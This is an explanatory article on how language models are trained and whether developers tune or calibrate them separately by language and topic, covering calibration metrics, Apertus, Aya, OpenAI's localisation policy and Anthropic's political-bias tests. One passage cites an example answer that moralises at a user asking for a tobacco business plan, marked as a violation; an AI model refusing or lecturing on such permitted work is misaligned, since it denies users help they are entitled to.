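# Do developers calibrate language models for each topic and each language?

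## How is a language model trained, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train these models on very large collections of text in many languages, then on examples of good answers and judgements of answer quality, so that the models follow instructions and give answers people find helpful and honest.

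Helpfulness and honesty are general aims that apply as much to a question about tax law in Polish as to one about cooking in English. Developers may also adjust their models for particular topics and languages. They could change how a model answers, including its tone, its caution and what it refuses, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Each stage of training offers a different opportunity to make either kind of adjustment.

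### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining comes first. Developers run the model over a passage and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that in fact came next. For a passage of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ they minimise a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the probability is only 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often tokens follow one another in the text. This training produces a base model, which predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

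Everything after this point is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model on them with the same next-token loss. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tune on multiple-choice questions, some of them medical. Each answer is a single letter, so the loss is just the negative logarithm of the probability of that letter. The method isn't limited to general conversation, so a developer with enough medical questions, or enough answers in Swahili, can apply it to those alone.

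Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing an example answer, so the next stage collects comparisons. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how people or a model produce a prompt with two candidate answers, and a rater picks the better one. Some versions also allow a tie.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contains a pair of answers like those a rater might compare. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. One answer sets out a structured plan. The other raises ethical questions that the user must address before any plan, and OpenAI marks it as a violation of its principles. OpenAI presents the pair as an illustration, not as training data, but a rater who applied the same principles would pick the plan. The data would then record the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, and at this point in training "helpful"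 is defined only by such records.

Models also learn honesty from raters' comparisons of answers. Suppose a rater compares two business plans. One quotes a nonexistent tobacco duty, and the other tells the user to look up the current rate. A rater who checks the figure will prefer the second plan, but one who does not may well prefer the first, because the invented number makes it look thorough. How reliably these comparisons reward honesty therefore depends on how well the rater knows the subject and the language.

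Written principles can make raters more consistent. OpenAI trains and evaluates its models against the Model Spec, its public document of intended behaviour. Human raters can use such a document as their instructions. A language model can also judge answers. Developers give it the prompt, the two answers and a principle such as "do not moralise at the user", and they record its choice in place of a person's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this approach as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, alongside Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that relies on a written list of principles. Such a document can include a passage on medicine or elections, which is one way to introduce topic-specific behaviour into an otherwise general training process. However, outsiders can't learn from the Spec how the training works, because OpenAI describes it as an interface and leaves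 out the training recipe.

### Turning comparisons into a better model

Comparisons only cover the answers that raters have seen. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as typically a small network on top of the last layer of a pretrained language model. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one:

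$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y_w)}{\exp r(x, y_w) + \exp r(x, y_l)}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If one is ahead by 2 points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between rewards matters, so a single reward means nothing by itself, and it is not the probability that an answer is true.

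Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. As *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, this step also includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, for example the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In symbols, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

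$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without it, training tends to produce odd answers that score highly but that no rater would want.

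Neither term compares the probability the model assigns to an answer with the chance that the answer is correct. That is one reason researchers examine this stage when a model is overconfident.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise on the comparisons directly, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

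$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the model favors the winning answer over the losing one more strongly than the reference model does. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) states that DPO needs less memory and computation than the two-step route. However, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model can do better than DPO when developers tune it carefully.

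For some tasks, a program can grade the model's work, so nobody has to judge it. The program compares the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates the arrival of this method in general assistants with Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and its scaling-up with the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Checkable tasks are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and a program cannot grade something like a letter of condolence, so this stage covers topics unevenly from the start. Language is less of an obstacle because a correct number is correct in any language, although somebody still has to supply the problems in each one.

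### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In everyday speech, to calibrate something is to adjust it for a purpose. A developer who trains a model to add warnings to its answers about drug doses, or to use polite forms in Japanese, has calibrated it in that sense. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, to describe how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that at every confidence level $p$, the share of answers that are right should also be $p$. For example, four in five of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right.

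A model can easily be well adjusted for a topic without being calibrated on it, and the reverse. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for medicine. Its tone improves, it refers people to a doctor when it should, and its accuracy may rise as well. If it now puts 95% on answers that are right 75% of the time, it is well adjusted for medicine but overconfident about it. Conversely, a base model that nobody has adapted to pharmacology might assign probabilities that match its accuracy on pharmacology questions and still be useless as an adviser. OpenAI also distinguishes the two, listing the calibrated expression of uncertainty beside personality and safety boundaries as aspects of behaviour that often require different techniques. It is clearer to call the adjustment of how a model answers "behavioural tuning" and to keep "calibration" for the match between confidence and accuracy.

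A model can be calibrated in this sense without being competent. Xiao and colleagues describe a model that gives 25% to each option of every four-option question. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but only a quarter of its answers are right. Calibration also describes a set of answers rather than any single answer. In an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model that always has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

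### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability that a model gives its answer, and there are several ways to obtain it, which need not agree.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate a model's confidence from its output probabilities. Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of each option's letter by the total for all the letters. If a model puts 0.40 on A, 0.08 on B, 0.01 each on C and D and the remaining half on other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 80%. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens, which brings the figure back to 0.9. The result still applies only to one particular wording, and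 a model that is confident in a fact but could phrase it in six ways will spread its probability over all six.

Repeated sampling deals with some of that difficulty. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 16 of 20 answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%. The method works without access to the internal probabilities. However, it takes 20 runs instead of one, and it needs a reliable way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

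The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that for fine-tuned models this stated figure is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. They also warn that it changes with the wording of the prompt, and that it depends both on whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that information into words accurately. Hedges and refusals also convey confidence but are hard to score. Most users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and hedging. A result about token probabilities does not establish whether the wording is calibrated, and a result in one language does not establish whether "probably" and its counterpart in another language correspond to the same accuracy.

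### Measuring the match

Once each answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, the most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

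$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has 90% confidence in 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are correct, so it is overconfident by 10 points. It has 60% confidence in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are correct, so it is underconfident by 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With all 100 answers in a single bin, average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%, so the ECE drops to 4 points, because underconfidence on some answers cancels part of the overconfidence on others. In the same way, a model can have a low overall ECE and still be poorly calibrated in every language or topic tested. Suppose a model answers 50 questions in each of two languages, always with 80% confidence, and gets 45 right in the first and 35 in the second. Its overall accuracy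 is 80%, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 10 points too low in the first language and 10 points too high in the second.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. AUROC, the third common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones. We can see how the three measures differ by keeping the 100 answers above fixed and changing only the confidence.

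| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 (as above) | 8 points | 0.194 | 59% |
| 80% and 65%, the true accuracy of each group | 0 | 0.187 | 59% |
| 74% on every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 50% |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that a model can bring ECE to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as in the last row. The second row, which distinguishes the two groups, still has the better Brier score. AUROC is the same for the first and second rows because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it less useful in deployment. That seems too strong as a general verdict, since a hospital that wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a doctor needs only the ranking. Accurate confidence values do matter for a rule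 such as "act without review above 90%".

All three measures require a person or program to decide whether each answer is correct. This is routine for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, but there is no agreed way to grade an open-ended answer that is half right. Even where the data needed for these measures exist, developers seldom report the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Developers may also have measured calibration without publishing the result.

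### High-resource and low-resource languages

Languages differ enormously in how much text exists to train a model on. Those with plenty are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. The usual measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that served as the main training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) classes a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, low-resource from 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low-resource below that. The paper's percentages for each language are dated, but its cut-offs still work on newer counts. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a language benchmark, lists shares for a crawl from early 2026.

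| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Speakers (millions) | Level by the cut-offs of Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 | high |
| German | 5.98% | 135 | high |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | medium |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 13 | extremely low |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.35 | extremely low |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its share of the training data. German's share is about nine times that of Arabic, though it has little more than a third as many speakers. Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset project for Indian languages. Hindi's share is also small in FineWeb-2, a large web collection that leaves out English. It accounts for 0.45% of the documents, compared with 13.26% for Russian, according to *Apertus*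 (2025), the report on an open multilingual model. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5%.

These shares are less precise than their decimals suggest. Common Crawl uses an automatic detector to identify the main language of each HTML page, and a long article counts the same as a short notice. Burkert and colleagues think the detector probably undercounts several languages in non-Latin scripts. The shares also change when whole websites are counted instead of pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Chinese at 1.3%, while Chinese accounts for about 5% of pages in Common Crawl. Developers also don't have to train on languages in the same proportions as the text they find.

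The shares are rough, but they correlate with real differences in ability. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and the quality of the result correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share. The gap between languages has been narrowing with successive model releases. This correlation cannot isolate the effect of pretraining text, because languages with many web pages also tend to have other advantages, including more attention from developers. Burkert and colleagues include that attention in their own grouping. They place Korean and Arabic in their top tier, above Czech, which has more web pages than either, because they say the major laboratories give those two languages dedicated post-training and evaluation. They work for a language-services company, and they do not document this investment language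 by language.

Web text is also only one kind of resource. In *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) object to calling Persian low-resource. It accounts for 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, slightly more than Arabic, and one Persian collection alone holds 72.9 billion tokens. Persian is short of labelled material for specialist fields and of preference data, which are used in the later stages of training and to check whether a model's confidence is right on medical or legal questions in Persian. A language can have enough text for pretraining and still lack the data a developer would need to tune a model for it or to measure the model's calibration in it.

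## Do developers tune their models separately for each language?

Developers that describe their methods in detail usually train one model on many languages and adjust for each language through the training data. They choose how much text in each language to include, how strictly to filter it and which extra examples to add. Some also release separate models for different regions, and OpenAI has started to make local versions of ChatGPT. Several developers test their models in many languages, but none of the developers' documents discussed here describes correcting a model's confidence separately in each language.

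Adding more Swahili to the training data may well make a model better at Swahili, and a Swahili test can show whether it did. Neither step ensures that answers given at 80% confidence in Swahili are right 80% of the time.

### One mixture for every language

Apertus's development is the easiest to trace from start to finish because its makers (the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS) publish the data and code along with the model. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

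According to *Apertus*, about 40% of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens were in languages other than English, a much larger share than most developers set aside. The team took its non-English web text from FineWeb-2, which covers 1,811 languages, and kept those languages in roughly the same proportions as in that dataset. A few big languages account for most of the non-English text. Hindi would make up roughly 0.2% of the whole mixture, based on its share of FineWeb-2's documents and assuming that Hindi documents are of average length.

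The team first treated languages differently when it filtered the text. It trained a separate classifier for toxic text in each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. For 20 high-resource languages, it also ran a quality filter that kept the best third of the documents, and later only the best tenth. For the remaining languages, it kept a random third, and later a random tenth, so that quality filtering would not shrink the high-resource languages' share of the data. Dutch web pages therefore went through two filters that the team did not apply to pages in Kinyarwanda. The team's reason is that the amount of text falls quickly beyond the largest languages. For the smaller languages, it relied on the filtering already built into FineWeb-2.

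The share of non-English web text also fell during pretraining, from about 41% of the data prepared for the first stage to 33% for the last, based on the token counts the team lists for each stage. English web text stayed between 54% and 58% throughout, so most of the lost share went to mathematics and code. The last stage partly made up for this with Wikipedia articles in many languages and 21 billion tokens of parallel text, in which the same passage appears in two languages.

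The team then did supervised fine-tuning on about 4.2 million examples by its itemised count (elsewhere it gives about 3.8 million). The examples covered 149 languages, fewer than a tenth of those in pretraining. The largest source, 1.27 million conversations in only eight languages, made up 30% of the examples. Questions and answers based on Wikipedia in many languages made up another 21%.

The smaller sources show more clearly what a developer does when it wants a model to work in a particular language. Romansh, the fourth national language of Switzerland, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The team built some 46,000 Romansh examples from dictionary entries, sentences paired with German, French, Italian or English, and exercises in telling the varieties apart. The dedicated set for African languages has 7,339 examples, less than a sixth as many. Numbers of speakers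 would hardly explain that difference. A Swiss public project had a mandate for Romansh and people who could supply the material, and I suspect most language-specific tuning happens in much the same way.

The team also included 1,000 problems with prompts in 42 languages and the reasoning in English, to encourage the model to carry its English reasoning over to the other languages. However, when the team removed examples whose licences were too restrictive under its rules, the average over six multilingual tests fell from 0.511 to 0.489 in a trial on an unfinished 8-billion-parameter model.

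For preference tuning, the team used a method that turns each reward into a rank. The fine-tuned model writes ten answers $y_1, \dots, y_{10}$ to a prompt $x$, a reward model scores them, and any further answer $y$ receives the share of the ten that it equals or beats:

$$R_q(x, y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x, y_j) \le r(x, y)\,\big]$$

An answer that scores at least as well as seven of the ten gets 0.7. Each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that marks down every Swahili answer by the same amount doesn't change the ranks. But if the reward model can't tell a good Swahili answer from a bad one, the ranks are close to random. The team used an existing reward model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million preference pairs.

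It is hard to work out how much this matters for any one language, because the team gives the number of prompts (380,537 ordinary ones and 72,698 on controversial subjects) but doesn't break them down by language. For the controversial prompts, another language model scored the answers against a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and most agreed with it. The same charter applies whatever language the user writes in, so this stage of the pipeline uses a national standard rather than a separate one for each language.

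| Stage of Apertus 1.0 | Size | Languages | Share in languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 1,811 | about 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 4.2 million examples | 149 | 57% of examples are in the groups labelled multilingual or regional |
| Preference tuning | 453,235 prompts | no breakdown | no breakdown |
| Testing | several benchmarks | 94 | not applicable |

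CSCS (2026) announced the next version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers continued pretraining the old models on about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger, including images and audio. Text made up roughly 60% of the new data for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Post-training now consists of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then DPO. The smaller model also gets a final round of training on the charter.

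The team added speech by converting written conversations with someone else's speech synthesiser, and had to drop 6,141 conversations in languages that the synthesiser didn't support. A language can therefore be in the text data but missing from the spoken data because of a tool the developer didn't build.

### Testing by language, and correcting confidence

Testing in many languages is well documented. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for the smaller new model, lists seven multilingual benchmarks, covering subjects including general knowledge, school mathematics and logic. It also lists three benchmarks on cultural knowledge, one of them about Switzerland. Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, has tested a small reasoning model on six benchmarks in 60 languages.

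Such tests need care because translated questions can leak into the training data. The Apertus team found an English training problem that matched an Urdu benchmark question. The fraction to simplify was the same, and only the language of the instruction differed. A search for identical documents would have missed the match. The team searched for shared runs of tokens instead and found hundreds of translated benchmark problems that would have inflated its scores.

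The benchmarks on the Apertus card measure whether answers are right or appropriate, and the card lists no calibration measure. A developer that runs a multiple-choice test in 40 languages could compute the ECE for each language from the same run with little extra work.

To correct a model's confidence in one language, such as Tamil, a developer would set aside graded questions in that language, find the adjustment that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on them, and apply that adjustment to every question in Tamil. Apertus's published account of post-training includes no such step. A developer could also make this correction without publishing it, particularly in a closed product where users see only the final text.

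Xu and colleagues released Apertus as it stood after each main stage of post-training, so anyone with a set of questions and correct answers in a language can measure at which stage the model's confidence stopped matching its accuracy.

### Separate models for regions

Cohere has gone further than most developers towards separate models, after changing its view of how many languages one model should cover. *Aya Model* (2024) describes an early project in which more than 3,000 collaborators helped build instruction data in 101 languages. The later Aya 23 family, based on Cohere's commercial Command model, covered only 23 languages, according to *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024).

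Tiny Aya, a newer and much smaller model with 3.35 billion parameters, goes back up to about 70 languages. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* names 67 of them and lists four chat models made from the same base model. "Global" is for the best balance across all languages, "Earth" for West Asian and African languages, "Fire" for South Asian languages, and "Water" for European and Asia-Pacific languages. The card mentions supervised fine-tuning and preference training but doesn't describe how the regional models differ in their data. Cohere Labs is clearly offering different models for different languages, but it groups the languages by large region, so "Water" covers Welsh, Finnish, Japanese and Khmer.

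The value of a specialist model depends on its purpose. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Tiny Aya base model to reason in the user's language. Many models reason in English even when the question is in Korean, so a Korean speaker who can't read English can't check the reasoning.

They combined three kinds of data. Most of the reasoning examples were in English, with about 1.7 million in the smaller of two versions and about 450,000 more in the final one. They also translated reasoning examples into 44 other languages, capped at about 5,000 each for most languages, with more for Arabic, French, German, Japanese and Korean. They then added about 4.9 million ordinary questions and answers without reasoning, in all 67 languages. Before translating, they removed prompts that asked for an exact word count or particular capital letters, because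 such instructions often don't work after translation.

The finished model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages. In the experiments, one model trained on all the regions together carried this behaviour over to new languages better than separate models trained for each region. Mixing the data also balanced accuracy and reasoning in the user's language better than training on one kind of data after another or merging separately trained models.

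The experiments weaken the assumption that a developer must build something separate for a language to serve it well. They don't show that Cohere's regional chat models were a mistake, because they concern reasoning in a very small model, and a user who only needs Hindi may not care how well the model handles a language it wasn't trained on.

Developers can train copies of a model on different languages and then merge them into a single model by combining their parameters. In the simplest form of merging, a developer takes the change that Basque training made to each parameter of a base model and adds it to the same parameter in the chat version. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) reports promising results from merges of this general kind for Basque and Catalan, among other languages. A model that merged several languages performed more evenly across them, but it usually did worse in each language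 than a model merged for that language alone. The research used other companies' models, so it doesn't show whether those companies merge languages in their own products.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes another use for a language branch. During pretraining, the company split off a copy of the model and continued to train it on data that was 90% multilingual. It then used this copy to collect better annotations in languages other than English for the main model. Human annotations still made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data, while translated reasoning data made up 34.6%.

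Organisations that didn't build the original model do much of the remaining language-specific work. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) describes Sarvam-m as a version of Mistral Small fine-tuned for use in India. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Singapore's SEA-LION project independently adapted Apertus and other models to several Southeast Asian languages. A list of what the large developers do therefore understates how much tuning by language there is. Outsiders can do this work freely only if the developer has released the model's parameters. Otherwise, they depend on whatever fine-tuning service the developer offers.

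### What the larger developers disclose

Companies are generally willing to say how many languages a model supports. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* advertises "40+ native languages" for that model family. The company's later model card, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, claims support for "dozens of languages" and names eleven. A product page could give the same number whether the company wrote and checked examples in every one of those languages or the model picked them up from web text and did passably on a test.

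Mofakhami and colleagues note that developers of large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often don't disclose which languages their reasoning data contains. They cite reports from DeepSeek and Qwen as examples. They also list Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek among the models that answer well in other languages, although work on their reasoning has focused on English. The only exception they name among leading laboratories' releases is Magistral, which Mistral advertises as reasoning in the user's language.

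The Apertus team makes a related complaint about pretraining, counting Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the models that concentrate on a small set of high-resource languages. It treats Qwen3 as an exception, though one with about a tenth as many languages as Apertus. The team has an interest in this comparison, and counting languages overstates the coverage of a model that saw only a few hundred pages of each. A model with fewer languages and careful post-training could easily serve more people.

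The best overall evidence on what developers of closed models disclose comes from an annual index compiled at Stanford. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies, including OpenAI and Google, on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not scored before. They still conclude that transparency has worsened.

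Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late. It describes the whole industry as opaque about training data. Companies are more willing to publish the results of capability tests, so an outsider is more likely to find a closed model's score in Bengali than the amount of Bengali in its post-training data.

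None of this establishes what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do internally. Burkert and colleagues may well be right about dedicated post-training for Korean and Arabic, but the index measures only what companies disclose. A company that keeps its training data secret could have a large team for each of 50 languages or no such teams.

### OpenAI's local versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has been more open about its rules for adapting ChatGPT to individual countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, sets out the company's policy on what it calls localisation. OpenAI argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most will want to adapt an existing one to their own language, laws and culture. It was already running a pilot in Estonia, where students use a version of ChatGPT that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was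 exploring pilots with other countries.

Under the policy, a local version of ChatGPT may differ in language and tone, but not in the substance or balance of its facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI also promises to mark any information it adds.

OpenAI sets some limits on every use of its models, whoever runs the service. It rules out helping with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and using the models to manipulate people or shut them out of civic life. Its promises about balanced facts and visible omissions appear in a separate list, for products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. It is less clear how those promises would apply if a government or a local company ran its own service on an adapted model.

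eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. This version would use the local Arabic dialect and restrict content in line with Emirati law. One person involved told Semafor that a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

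It is hard to see how a chatbot could do that without changing the balance of facts. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and eWeek got it second-hand. The same article reports that OpenAI would keep offering the standard ChatGPT in the country and would tell users when a request ran into legal limits, which matches the published policy.

The two cases also differ in what is known about the model's weights (its parameters). OpenAI's policy doesn't specify how it adapts a model. For Estonia, it could put the curriculum into the instructions the model receives before each conversation or let the model search school documents, neither of which would change the weights. For the Emirates, eWeek reports that OpenAI is applying "post-training techniques" to its existing model. Taken literally, that means further training, which changes the weights. This would be the clearest reported case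 of a leading closed developer tuning a model for one country. But journalists sometimes use such terms loosely, and OpenAI's own document doesn't confirm the report.

Tone is also harder to separate from substance than the policy suggests, because tone includes how certain an answer sounds. Suppose OpenAI found that users in one country dislike hedging and trained the local version to drop "probably" from its answers. The facts would stay the same, and the model's internal probabilities might too, but users there would take an answer with a 70% chance of being right as certain. A developer that adjusts tone for each country would therefore have to check stated confidence in each one, and the localisation policy includes no such check.

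## Do developers tune their models separately for each topic?

Developers tune their models separately for some topics, mostly a few sensitive ones. They have specific rules and tests for politics, suicide and health, and describe dedicated training for some of these. For most other subjects, such as contract law or gardening, they describe only general training and perhaps a test of how often the answers are right. None of the developers discussed here reports adjusting a model's confidence topic by topic to match its accuracy.

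A published test is weak evidence of topic-specific training. A company that reports a score for political balance may not have trained the model on politics at all. It may also have raised the score by changing the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, instead of training the model further.

### Political balance

Companies have commercial reasons to care about political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes an order by President Trump that requires political neutrality in chatbots from companies that do business with the US government. Anthropic published its method for measuring bias a week before the deadline for federal guidance on that order. But it had been addressing political bias in the training of its Claude models since early 2024, so the order can't have been its original reason for doing so.

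Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should give balanced information, avoid volunteering political opinions and choose neutral terms over loaded ones. If a user asks, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, so it shouldn't treat a false claim as half true for the sake of balance.

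Anthropic trains this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Of the cases here, this is the most specific account of a leading developer training a model for one topic. Anthropic doesn't report how much the traits contributed to the results, and it also includes the target behaviour in the system prompt of its own chat product. Companies that build other products on Claude through its API can set different instructions.

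The test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for one supporting the Republicans'. A second model compares the two answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair scores low on even-handedness. This model also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether either request was refused.

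In Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one. Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as bias.

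Later models have done better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from humorous stories that argue for a political position and from requests to persuade the user. Anthropic doesn't link the gain to any particular change in training. The scores are close to the maximum, and the test mainly covers American politics, with one short prompt at a time.

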